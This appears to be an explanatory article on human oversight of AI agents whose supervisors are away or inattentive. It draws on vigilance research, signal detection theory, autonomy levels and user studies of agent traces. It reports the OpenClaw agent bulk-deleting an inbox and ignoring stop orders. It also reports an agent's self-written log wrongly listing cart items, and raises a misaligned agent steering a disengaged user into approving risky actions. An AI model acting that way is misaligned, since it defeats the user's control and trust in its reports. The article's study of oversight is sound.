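# Human oversight of autonomous agents when the supervisor is absent or not paying attention

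## What a human supervisor does, and how one can be absent

Human oversight of an AI agent is an arrangement in which a person can approve, correct or stop what the agent does. Someone can nominally hold this role while being away or not paying attention. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy her mailbox and goes to lunch. The agent files some newsletters, archives old receipts, and then plans to delete the remaining 4,000 messages at once. Most of them are junk, but a few are the only record of a contract. Depending on how the developer built the software, the agent may stop and ask her, or it may carry on while listing its actions on a screen that nobody is watching. If it asks, she may see the question on her phone and tap "yes" out of habit, because she has been tapping "yes" all morning.

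Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* emphasizes the pursuit of complex goals with limited direct supervision. Under the second definition, the supervisor's absence is part of the design, because people want agents partly so that they can step away while the agents work.

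The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details (here, "delete" and a list of messages). Ordinary software around the model, called the harness in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), then carries out the call. A developer can put a person between the writing of a tool call and its execution.

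An approval request, also called a confirmation or a permission prompt, is a pause in which the agent asks the supervisor to allow or refuse an action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a typical request shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a list of answers. The list includes yes, no, and a yes that also saves a rule letting the same command run without a prompt next time. The harness enforces these rules regardless of the model's output. A user's written instruction, such as "ask me before deleting anything", influences what the model tries to do, but only a permission rule changes what the harness allows.

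An interruption is a stop or correction that the supervisor starts without being asked. Anthropic treats approving and interrupting as separate ways to supervise Claude Code, and OpenAI lists them under separate headings in its safety practices. An approval request comes to the supervisor, but to interrupt, she has to notice for herself that something is going wrong.

### Approving and watching

The usual names for these two positions, "in the loop" and "on the loop", are easy to confuse. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead distinguish them causally, by what happens if the supervisor does nothing. She is a gate if nothing can go ahead without her, and a switch if the process runs anyway but she can stop or change it. They illustrate this with a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human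 has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change of kind, although the scale presents it as one more step in machine authority. They are plainly right when the supervisor is absent, because her silence blocks a deletion at level 5 and permits it at level 6.

Developers can also easily turn a gate into a switch by accident. A developer who is tired of stalled agents might add a timer, so that an unanswered request counts as a yes after ten minutes. The prompt looks the same as before, but the agent now goes ahead unless the supervisor refuses in time.

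One person can hold both positions at once, since the test applies to each decision separately. For example, if the mailbox agent needs approval to delete messages but not to archive them, its user is a gate for deletions and a switch for archiving. She can also supervise before or after the agent acts. If she reads the log in the evening, she can only change how the agent behaves tomorrow, unless the system holds the day's deletions in a batch until she has reviewed them. Or she can set limits before she leaves, such as forbidding the agent to delete any message with an attachment. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight and suggest that it may stay workable where agents act too fast for anyone to react. It also doesn't require anyone to be present while the agent works.

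Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, that only the person with the switch is an overseer in the proper sense. A person whose click the process needs is part of that process, and if she clicks "approve" without judging, she is not an overseer at all. Everyday usage is looser, and an approver who reads carefully does protect the mailbox. But her role involves a conflict, because the person who approves an agent's steps is usually also the user who wants the job done, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Where this is unavoidable, Baum and Laux would have a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, which is feasible in a company but less so for private email.

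*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which the developer designed the agent to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, so the same model with the same tools can sit at any of the five levels. The levels apply to the mailbox as follows.

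| Level | User's role | What happens in the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user sorts her mail, and the agent helps when she calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both sort mail, and she can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and sorts, and consults her about which senders matter; she can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and turns to her only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants a sign-off on something consequential |
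| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; she can read its log and use an emergency off-switch |

The approver corresponds to level 4, but the watcher is harder to place. At level 5 she can only shut everything down, while pausing the agent belongs to level 3 and taking over its work to level 2. "A human can step in" may therefore mean any of three different powers, and it is worth finding out which one a product provides.

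Feng and colleagues leave several questions open at level 4: how an agent can know which actions are consequential enough to ask about, how a developer can keep approval from turning into rubber-stamping, and whether a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, could lead a disengaged user step by step into approving risky actions. The last two concern a user who has the role of approver but isn't really filling it. No level on the scale can rule that out, because a level describes the job that the design leaves for a person, and the person may stop paying attention to it.

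### Three kinds of absence

A user who is at lunch is away. A user who is at her desk, writing a document with the agent's window open beside it, is present but inattentive. A user may also answer every request within a second without reading any of them. Oversight is lost in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common.

When the supervisor is away, she doesn't respond to prompts, and rewording them doesn't help. A presence check, which tests whether someone is there, can detect her absence from something as simple as the time since the last key press. The system can then try to reach her elsewhere, pass the decision to another person or to an automated reviewer (a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks actions), or apply a fallback, which is a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

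An inattentive user who is typing still passes the presence check. To detect her inattention, the system needs an attention check, such as gaze tracking, that tests whether she is attending to this task. The system can also make dangerous steps stand out from harmless ones or give her less to monitor, since people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. It would be unfair to blame such lapses on laziness. The paper makes the ability to stay attentive a condition of effective oversight, so an arrangement that no ordinary person could attend to is ineffective by design.

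The user who answers without reading is the hardest to detect, because she is looking at the prompt and the log records that a human approved a deletion. Since she always answers, the agent never uses its fallback for unanswered requests. Louder or more frequent requests are likely to make things worse because of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without scrutiny after many requests. It might help to ask her less often and to state the stakes in each request, for example that the agent will permanently delete 4,000 messages, including 12 from her lawyer.

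Fixing one kind of absence can cause another. Sending approval requests to the user's phone lets her answer when she is away from her desk, but it also means she decides about the 4,000 messages on a small screen while eating lunch. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. A design that only measures presence, or only counts answers, will miss cases where the supervisor responds without paying attention.

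### Four links between a harmful action and a stop

Suppose that the agent is about to do something harmful. For the supervisor to prevent it, the action has to come up for her attention, she has to see it before it is too late, she has to recognise it as harmful, and her refusal or stop order has to work. The probability that all of this happens is a product:

P(harm stopped) = P(action flagged) × P(seen in time, given flagged) × P(judged harmful, given seen) × P(stop works, given that judgement)

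An action is "flagged" for an approver when the system raises an approval request, and for a watcher when the action appears on her screen in a form she could notice. Where the agent decides when to ask, the first link corresponds to confirmation recall, the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asks. Another common measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer blocks. It mostly reflects the third link. A test that puts a prompt in front of a volunteer and waits for an answer ensures that she sees it, so its catch rate leaves out failures that occur because a reviewer is away.

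The conditions in Sterz and colleagues overlap with much of the formula. They require that the person knows enough about the situation, is able to attend and to act on a decision, and has real causal power over the system, which she lacks if the stop button is broken. They also require that she wants to reduce the risk, which the formula does not list separately. A user who suspects that the deletion is a mistake, but lets it proceed because she is sick of the mailbox, fails between the third link and the fourth.

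With invented numbers, let the agent flag 90 per cent of harmful actions, let the user see 60 per cent of those in time, let her judge half of what she sees to be harmful, and let the stop work 95 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.26

Out of 100 harmful actions, 90 produce a request. The user sees 54 of those in time, recognises 27 as harmful, and stops about 26. Although two of the four steps succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, she still fails to stop roughly three quarters of the harmful actions.

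The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, which here is 0.5. That tells a developer where to spend effort. A flawless stop button would raise the total from 0.26 to 0.27, and flawless flagging would raise it to about 0.29. If the user recognised every harmful action that she saw, the total would be 0.51. A gate that waits for as long as it takes also changes the sum, because there is then no such thing as seeing the request too late. The second link goes to 1 and the total to 0.43, at the price of an agent that stands idle until she comes back. (The formula counts only what the person stops. A fallback that refuses unanswered requests prevents some harm without her. It also takes no account of false alarms, so a user who refused everything would score very well and have a very untidy mailbox.)

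Any of these links can fail. In February 2026 Willison (2026) reposted an account by Summer Yue, whom 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* identifies as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue was away from the computer but watching on her phone, and she understood at once what was happening. Over about three minutes she sent several messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it. The first link failed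 because no approval request appeared, though she noticed the deletions herself. The last link failed too. Her instruction to wait and her orders to stop were only messages to the agent, with no permission rule or independent off-switch to enforce them.

Each factor in the formula is a conditional probability, counting only the cases that got through the earlier links. By the chain rule of probability, the product is exact even if the links aren't independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose the request and the stop order both travel over the user's phone connection, which works 80 per cent of the time. A stop order sent at a random moment would get through at most 80 per cent of the time. But if the user has just seen the request, the connection was working a moment ago, so 95 per cent is a reasonable figure for the stop order. Multiplying by 0.8 instead would count the same outage twice.

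Dependence also means that improving one link can weaken others. Suppose a developer is worried about the 10 per cent of harmful actions that never reach the user, and makes the agent ask about nearly everything, which raises flagging to 0.99. The user now gets far more requests, so she sees only half of the harmful ones in time and reads those so hastily that she recognises three in ten. If the stop works as before, the overall chance of stopping a harmful action is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.14, a little over half of what it was when the agent asked less.

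## Why attention fails when people monitor automation

Two of the four links between a harmful action and a stop depend on the supervisor's attention, since she has to see the action in time and recognise it as harmful. Psychologists have studied how people fail at this since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on the alertness of tank crews, reports that the observers missed more and more blips as a watch went on, although they had extensive training and every reason to try hard. In 1943 the Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

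### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a task that was as tedious as watching a radar screen but much easier. A participant watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face in equal steps, one each second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, or about 12 times per half-hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. At either rate, at least 99 per cent of its movements were normal.

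Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first 30 minutes and then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. The people who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth gave two further groups something else to attend to. One group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it improved sharply when the call came. The other group also watched a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this had no effect. A supervisor's plan to be extra careful during the risky part of a job is therefore unlikely to help much.

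Other laboratories found the same fall in detection, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces three curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. Detection falls from about 85 per cent to about 75 per cent in one curve, and from near 70 per cent to slightly above 50 per cent in the other two.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 such studies and drew a more cautious conclusion. For stationary signals, such as a flash of light, he found that the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses for moving signals to tired eyes as well as failing attention. He also complained that none of the studies really met his criteria. Few had established how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and many averaged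 their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the period when detection falls fastest. The early decline is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the task, and these studies don't provide a figure for someone watching a mailbox agent. Mackworth's participants also knew exactly what a signal looked like, which the agent's user often doesn't.

### Sensitivity, criterion and rare dangers

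A supervisor may let a dangerous action through because it looks harmless to her, or because it looks a little suspicious but not enough to refuse. Signal detection theory separates these two cases. It assumes that every action gives her some impression of danger, and that dangerous actions give stronger impressions on average than safe ones, although the two ranges overlap. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Her response criterion is the strength of impression at which she starts to refuse.

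A refusal of a dangerous action is a hit, and a refusal of a harmless one is a false alarm. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, both quantities follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A positive c means she is reluctant to refuse.

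Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are dangerous. The user refuses 80 per cent of the dangerous actions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, so she is good at telling them apart (d′ is about 2.5). On average, she correctly refuses 1.6 dangerous actions (0.8 × 2) and mistakenly refuses 49.9 harmless ones (0.05 × 998). Only about 3 per cent of her refusals (1.6 of 51.5) are correct, and the rest delay her own work without preventing any harm.

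She will probably respond by refusing less. Suppose she raises her criterion until she refuses only 1 per cent of harmless actions. If her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate drops from 80 to about 56 per cent. About 10 per cent of her refusals are now correct, so her judgement appears to her to have improved, but she lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. If her hit rate had fallen to 56 per cent while her false alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent, d′ would have dropped to about 1.8, because she had become worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

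Reluctance isn't irrational in itself. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should refuse an action only when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one, where

β = (harmless actions ÷ dangerous actions) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed danger)

The first factor here is 998 ÷ 2, or 499. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a perfect decision-maker with her sensitivity would catch only about one dangerous action in ten. If a missed danger is 499 times as bad as a false refusal, β falls to 1 and she should be much more willing to refuse. She needs to know what is at stake to set a sensible criterion, so approval requests should include that information.

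People report a signal more readily when it appears more often. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The larger disc appeared on between 2 and 36 per cent of trials. When it was more common, people reported it more often both when it was there and when it wasn't. Several experiments also found that people who trained with frequent signals did better later than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test.

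The same arithmetic applies to an automated alarm. If software flagged 80 per cent of dangerous actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones, 97 per cent of its warnings would be false. People commonly start to neglect such an alarm. Designers often cause this high share of false warnings by choosing a threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

### What declines during a watch

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on watch lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling signals from noise, or adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report a signal. That year, Broadbent and Gregory reported a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. In 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, said that the criterion consistently became stricter with time,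 and that sensitivity fell by about 20 per cent in the cases where it fell significantly.

Craig suggested in 1978 that much of the vigilance decrement might come from people learning the true rate of signals. They report too many at first because they expect too many, then adjust their reports to match the true rate. He found strong support for this in 30 published studies. On this account, a user who approves an agent's proposals more freely as the morning goes on may have learned that almost all of them are fine, and need not be tired.

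Parasuraman's 1979 analysis found that sensitivity fell only in tasks where events came quickly, about every 2.5 seconds or faster, and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. An agent's log could easily meet both conditions, because the lines scroll past and the user has to compare each with an instruction she wrote an hour ago. An approval request that stops the agent and shows the instruction beside the proposed action would remove both conditions. The boundary became less clear in 1995, when See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, with an average effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55 on a standardised scale.

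In 2016 Thomson and colleagues challenged that whole body of evidence. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. When a person becomes more cautious, hits and false alarms should both fall, but a false-alarm rate already close to zero can barely fall. The formulas then show a loss of sensitivity even though none has occurred. To test this, Thomson's group asked people to respond to the names of four-legged creatures and gave some participants difficult non-targets, the names of creatures without four legs, to provoke false alarms. When the analysis compared targets only with these difficult non-targets, participants still became more cautious, but the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the methods and the theory in 2017, and *The vigilance decrement* partly agrees with them because Thomson's group ignored large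 parts of the literature.

The most useful recent work adds a third possibility, the lapse, in which a person briefly stops taking in the display. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signal so they could estimate all three effects separately. They found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large existing data set the following year, they found evidence of lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. The stricter criterion is therefore the safest finding, and lapses are a good candidate for explaining much of the rest. A clearer display does little during a lapse because the person isn't looking at it. Supervisors who refuse less often because they have correctly learned that refusals are usually mistakes will gain little from a break.

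### Why people stop watching

According to one group of theories, attention is a limited resource that monitoring uses up faster than it recovers. This fits the finding that performance often declines faster on harder tasks. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, performance fell from the first signal onward. People also find vigilance tasks stressful, and their adrenaline and noradrenaline levels rise during them, which would be surprising if the work were undemanding.

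Other theories attribute the decline to underload, meaning that the task gives people too little to do and their minds drift. Broadbent wrote in 1958 that a person who watches one source for a long time will briefly take in information from others. Adams and his colleagues found support for the underload view when they gave people complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources. They saw little or no decline over several hours, although people still missed signals. But extra demand doesn't reliably help. Loeb and colleagues found that a small increase helped, but a larger one lowered performance and brought the decline back.

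In their 2013 opportunity-cost account, Kurzban and colleagues propose that people remain able to pay attention but have less and less reason to. The feeling of effort reflects the value of the other things the mind could be doing. If so, a user with an unfinished report on her desk should stop attending to the agent's log sooner than one with nothing else to do, and performance should recover at once if the task suddenly matters more.

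A simple version of the depletion account doesn't easily explain the effect of the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment. A short message could hardly have restored resources used up by an hour of watching, yet detection rose sharply. But the call was also an interruption, so it doesn't show whether motivation or novelty caused the improvement, and people may have reserves for a short burst of effort. The half-hour break is even less informative, because all three accounts predict recovery after a rest. In a 2019 experiment, jumping spiders' correct detections fell from about 57 to 40 per cent over three periods of roughly four minutes, while people's fell from about 80 to 70 per cent. In a follow-up, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. An account that relies entirely on daydreaming about other projects doesn't easily explain the spider results.

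Teichner observed that every theory could explain the decline in vigilance, and that this mostly showed how little anyone understood it. More than fifty years later, *The vigilance decrement* still concludes that no single explanation is enough and that several causes often operate at once. Designers can still find a remedy that works without knowing which theory is right.

### When the machine is usually right

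Mackworth's participants looked for signals without help, whereas an agent's supervisor watches a system that usually does the job correctly, which gives her another reason not to look. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it has been reliable. Automation bias, a related term, means using the system's output in place of one's own search or judgement. The supervisor may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow its advice despite available evidence that the advice is wrong. A user makes the second mistake if she approves the deletion of 4,000 messages, including her contract, without opening any because the agent labelled them junk in its summary.

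In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. Participants carried out flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when the system missed a fault. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at noticing missed faults.

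When monitoring the system was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that participants who had other tasks could also see the failures but gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. A user who writes a report with the agent's window open beside it is in the same position. Variable reliability probably helped people with several tasks because it kept reminding them that the automation could fail, but that doesn't justify making an agent less reliable on purpose.

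Repeated failures also give people a chance to learn. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) removed that chance by having the automation fail only once in a session. Fewer people noticed the failure when they had several tasks at once, and fewer noticed it late in the session than early. For agents, a single failure after a long run of correct work matters most, since one wrong deletion can do serious damage.

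### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor who notices that something is wrong still has to understand it. Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, divides situation awareness into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, and then took the system away. People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had still perceived the facts but understood them less well. The loss was smaller among people who had kept some part in the decisions.

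A user may be able to repeat every line of an email agent's log without knowing why the agent moved a contract to a folder called "Old". If she then has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it finish, she can't tell from the log which choice would leave the mailbox in a worse state.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled experiments on the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over more stages of a task and more of the work within each stage. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they lost situation awareness and coped worse when it failed. Both problems increased most clearly when automation went beyond analysing information and started to select actions, as agents do. The result averages over experiments with very different kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish a safe level of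 automation for an agent managing a mailbox, but it supports letting the agent sort and summarise messages while the user chooses what to delete.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these problems would get worse as automation improved. She was writing about people who ran industrial plants.

Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient. But designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to deal with the consequences. Designers also leave her the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. She also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

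An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, which fades when she doesn't use it. She also needs to know the current state of the process. An operator who controls the process by hand builds up this knowledge as she works, but one who steps in when the alarm sounds has to reconstruct it under time pressure. The process is probably behaving abnormally at that moment, so she needs to be more skilled than usual, even though monitoring instead of operating has made her less skilled.

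Bainbridge cites vigilance research to argue that even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The designer may therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If the designer brought in the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check in real time that each decision is correct, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise.

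Bainbridge's argument rests on incentives and skills rather than an experiment, and parts of it fit some agents better than others. An agent can often pause indefinitely before it deletes anything, which removes the time pressure an operator faces when a chemical process keeps running. People also don't need much manual skill to sort their own mail. The argument fits much better when a programmer has approved an agent's code for six months and now has to repair a fault in a program she has never properly read. Her tests serve as an automatic alarm, and if the agent wrote those too, she has a practical reason to ask Bainbridge's question about who watches the alarm.

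### When low checking is reasonable

Supervisors can leave actions unchecked without being complacent. If checking takes time and failures are rare and do little harm, a sensible person checks little. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate for their situation will miss some failures. Moray argued in 2003 that researchers should compare people's checking with that rate, and not infer complacency merely from a missed failure.

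In the earlier example, suppose that each check takes ten seconds. Checking all 1,000 actions takes nearly three hours and catches 1.6 dangerous ones. She therefore spends about an hour and three-quarters per catch, even before she deals with her false refusals. That time is well worth spending to prevent the lost contract, but not to prevent some misfiled newsletters.

A user learns little about rare failures from experience. If 2 actions in 1,000 are dangerous and they occur at random, there is a 55 per cent chance that she will see none in the first 300. She could then reasonably conclude that failures are uncommon, but not that they never happen. An agent that is reliable in one setting may also be unreliable in another. Summer Yue, for example, could not have learned from her small test inbox what OpenClaw would do in her real one.

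Parasuraman and colleagues could attribute missed failures to complacency with more confidence because people in their study detected failures well when monitoring was their only task. But people with several tasks have to divide their attention, and if the other tasks mattered, they may have missed some failures because they were doing those tasks properly.

### Remedies with measured effects

Rest is the best-supported remedy. In Mackworth's experiment, half an hour off restored detection completely, but much shorter pauses can also help. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted one group for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses to a second signal. The same year, McCormack found that a pause after 40 minutes made people respond faster again, and that longer pauses helped more. Noyes writes in a history of the subject that shorter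 working periods and feedback also helped Mackworth's observers, as did amphetamines in the short term.

Making the signal stand out also helps. In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, abruptly raising the volume of the sounds halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of the session. Visible signals are easier to detect the longer they last, up to about four seconds, and people detect a signal better when they can both see and hear it. Supervisors lose this advantage when a scrolling log uses the same wording for archiving as for permanent deletion, and they would also lose it if alarms constantly sounded for harmless actions.

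Practice can help if the target is consistent. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they recognised their targets automatically, and found that their detection did not decline over time in those tasks. People might learn to recognise the word "delete" automatically, but probably not to recognise that a particular deletion is a mistake. Giving people part of the work back is more promising for such judgements. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy temporarily returned an automated task to manual control, and people were better at detecting failures after the automation resumed. A mailbox agent could ask its user to sort every fiftieth batch herself, which would also show her what the agent has been deciding on her behalf.

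Planted failures affect the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before responding. In clock experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, researchers reduced the decline in detection by adding artificial signals that resembled the real ones. Artificial signals that looked clearly different didn't help. Suppose that a developer mixes 20 planted dangerous actions into the 1,000 real ones, and that the user still catches 80 per cent of dangers and refuses 5 per cent of harmless actions. She now makes 67.5 refusals, of which 17.6 are correct, so a refusal is right about 26 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent, which makes refusing worthwhile again. But if she can tell the planted actions from the real ones, she may look out only for the planted ones.

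The experiments on signal rate suggest that planting dangers would also increase false alarms, because people raise more of them when they expect more signals. The harness must ensure that a planted deletion has no effect if the user approves it, and she should learn afterwards that it was a test, since feedback is part of what helps. The developer can also use the 20 planted dangers to estimate her catch rate during ordinary work, because he knows the correct answer to each, whereas the two real dangers might go unnoticed. However, he can only plant the kinds of danger he has thought of, so a good score doesn't show that she would notice a new kind.

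## Watching an agent at work and stopping it in time

A user can supervise an agent without approval requests by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. She follows either a live view of its screen or its trace, a running list of the agent's steps and its stated reasons for them. The agent doesn't wait for her, so she has to judge its actions quickly as well as correctly.

### How long an interruption takes

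To interrupt an agent, the user has to notice that something has happened, understand what it means, decide to stop the agent, and get the stop order through. She succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(effect)

where t(effect) is the time from the first visible sign of the action until it does its harm. Suppose the mailbox agent announces in its trace that it will email a contract to the wrong client, and sends the email 60 seconds later. A user who is reading the trace might take 2 seconds to notice the line, 10 to understand it, 3 to decide and 7 to stop the agent. She finishes with 38 seconds to spare.

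Now suppose she is writing a report and glances at the trace every ten minutes. Understanding, deciding and stopping still take 20 seconds, so she has to look within 40 seconds of the announcement. The announcement can come at any moment between two glances, so her chance of stopping the agent in time is 40 in 600, or about 7 per cent. Doing everything after the glance twice as fast would raise that only to 8 per cent, while looking twice as often would raise it to 13 per cent. If the mail program held every outgoing email for another ten minutes, she would always see the announcement in time, as long as she kept glancing.

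Stopping an agent one second after it sends a payment or an email prevents none of the harm, but a late stop can still limit a bulk deletion because the harm builds up gradually. At ten messages a second, the agent needs 400 seconds to delete 4,000 messages, so a user who stops it after a minute saves 3,400 of them.

Researchers who study automated driving measure a similar interval, called takeover time. It runs from the car's request that the driver take over to her first action at the wheel or pedals, and they measure it in seconds. These times give a sense of scale but apply only loosely to agents. The car sounds an alarm, while an agent's trace can grow without anything alerting the user. The driver can see most of what she needs to know by looking at the road, and she has a few practised responses, such as braking. The agent's user may have to work out from text what happened ten minutes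 ago in a program she hasn't opened. Takeover time also ends with the driver's first action, even if that action is a mistake. People have usually needed minutes to judge an agent's work.

### What people miss in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for web-browsing agents that shows the agent's plan, each action, screenshots and the live browser. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

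Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants working with the agent got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium sums wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two. The agent writes the log itself, so the log can contain the same mistakes as the work.

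A shorter trace is easier to read but doesn't necessarily help people find errors. In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's general approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that approach but hides mistakes in individual steps.

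For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. Participants took nearly four minutes on average to judge a finished answer with either interface. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary interface and 77 per cent with the new one. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, half of them about wrong answers, and the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers both times. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary interface. Participants who spotted an error did so faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers had prepared the checklists by hand from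 the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even if that reasoning wrongly treated it as met.

### Checking without finding the fault

Programmers have an advantage over someone checking aquarium prices, because they can run the agent's work and see whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well programmers use this advantage. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. One used to scroll through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which, they said, "snapped me out of it". Several didn't realise they weren't checking until something visibly went wrong, so the researchers designed their main experiment around visible and invisible faults.

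In that experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with an agent. Two of the six results were correct, two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

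Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, the largest drop between any two stages. They produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 tasks, recognised it in 30 and went on to fix it in 26. They fixed the other two faults by less targeted checking or by reading the code. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code can miss the input that exposes a fault, such as a refund.

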